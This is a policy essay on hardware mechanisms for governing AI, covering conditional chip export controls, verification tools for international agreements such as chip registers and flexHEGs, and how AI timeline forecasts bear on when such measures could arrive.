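Conditional export permission could lead a company to start designing security features before any law requires them. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the think tank IFP, Burga suggests that BIS restrict exports of ordinary chips more tightly than exports of chips with approved security features. Under Burga's draft, a buyer in certain countries could have imported only 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, down from 1,700, unless the chips had a security certificate. At Burga's assumed price of $25,000 a chip, the certificate would have been worth up to $37.5 million a year in sales to each such buyer.

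Companies could qualify for a higher export limit with location checks from 60 days after publication, or with functions that slow a misused chip from 10 months after. Ten months is too short to design new circuits and leaves little time for firmware. This deadline does less harm as a condition for the higher limit than it would as a mandate, because a company that isn't ready can still export under the lower limit. Burga argues that mandating immature functions could force companies to adopt expensive or ineffective ones, but would accept a mandate for location checks, which use functions the chips already have.

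In 2016, BIS set a precedent in data security by exempting sensitive data from normal export restrictions if companies encrypted it to a high standard. Burga reports that all the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard. But encryption was already a mature technology, so the example doesn't show that a similar reward would produce a new chip.

BIS seems to have removed the exception that Burga wanted to change. It belonged to the Diffusion Rule of January 2025, most of which BIS rescinded in November 2026. But the November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-owned customers. BIS could now offer easier licences in those countries for chips that pass location checks, and from 2030 for chips with a protected counter.

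A company would have to trust in 2027 that BIS will keep its promise in 2030, which is hard after the government stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to meet published limits. A promise in a law, with a stable period like the one for truck engines, would be more credible than one in a BIS rule. Even then, Burga would not extend the promise to China or Russia, because a government with enough money and skill might defeat the security features.

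### What to prepare before there is an agreement

Governments can also start multi-year work before they agree on any limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists six things that need an early start. One is the flexHEG, which the paper estimates would take one to three years to add to existing servers and two to five years to build into new chips, including the time for those chips to spread. Five years is less than Petrie and Aarne's 7.9 years, and seems too low if growth slows.

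The easiest measure is a register of existing chips, which needs no new technology. Records get harder to reconstruct as chips change hands, so each year of delay makes the register less complete. Governments could ask large cloud companies where their chips are and track the resale of H100s. The report also recommends tracking the factories and suppliers that make AI chips, since a register is of little use if a country can produce chips in secret.

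Rival governments would need a data center that both trust, where inspectors could repeat part of a company's declared training and compare the results. Building it would be easier than verifying the equipment. Each government would have to satisfy itself that no chip designer, factory or memory supplier had hidden a back door, which could take years of joint work.

Another idea is a chip that can run finished models but can't practically train new ones. The report estimates that developing and testing one would take at least two years, plus the time to make it in volume. OpenAI's Jalapeño is designed for inference, but a determined owner might still be able to train with it. Some existing inference chips lack operations that training needs, but a skilled government might do those operations on other chips. Limiting the data connections between groups of chips looks more practical. A group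 of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external connection that carries text easily but is far too slow for training across many groups. This needs only small changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check for added cables.

The last item is protecting the trained models. If a thief copies a model, the copies can run anywhere, and no one can monitor them all. Security against theft by the most capable governments could take many years to build.

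Ansari gives another reason to start early: only a few companies can make advanced AI chips today, and this concentration makes hardware rules enforceable. If China or others build up their own production while researchers are still developing the mechanisms, a rule will cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

### If advanced AI arrives in 2027

The strongest objection to this timetable is that it may be too slow. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

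If that forecast is right, even the software checks might start only after the most important developments, and new circuits would arrive three years too late. Old chips would still provide 10% of computing power in mid-2033. Anyone confident in the forecast should put nearly all their effort into measures that can work within months, such as inspections, registers, billing records and the remote-access rule.

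The forecast relies heavily on one recent estimate, by the evaluator METR, that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. The group's dates have also moved a lot. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put measured progress at about 65% of the pace in the group's earlier scenario. At that pace, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) then moved one forecaster's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, the most bullish member gave only even odds of a superhuman researcher before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects other reactions, including those of many skeptics and one prediction of superintelligence by 2030.

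The forecast dates have mostly moved earlier, so past changes are no reason to relax. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and Lifland and colleagues want governments to slow it through an international agreement. If they succeed, the agreement may have to last for many years, and inspectors would need better tools than seals and billing records. New circuits would then arrive in time to be useful. The research program for flexHEGs would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is cheap even if the chance that anyone will need them in the 2030s is only one in five.

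Others worry that a rushed government would make a bad design permanent. Phone makers agreed in 2009 to use micro-USB, and if the EU had written that connector into law, it would have had to change the law to allow USB-C. A bad circuit is worse because nobody can replace it in chips already sold. The Clipper chip's checksum was too short to stop users from bypassing the government's access, an error that more public testing might have caught.

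Regulators can reduce this risk by requiring only the basic parts, namely an identity key, secure boot, protected memory and a counter, to be built into the circuit. Firmware would control what is reported and which limits apply, so manufacturers could correct those parts later. However, this gives attackers more code to search for flaws and gives more power to whoever controls the signing key.

An off-switch needs more caution than a counter. A faulty counter produces wrong numbers that inspectors can check against electricity use, but a faulty off-switch could shut down data centers around the world. Regulators could reasonably require a counter from the end of 2030 but not require off-switches until independent teams have spent several years trying to break them.
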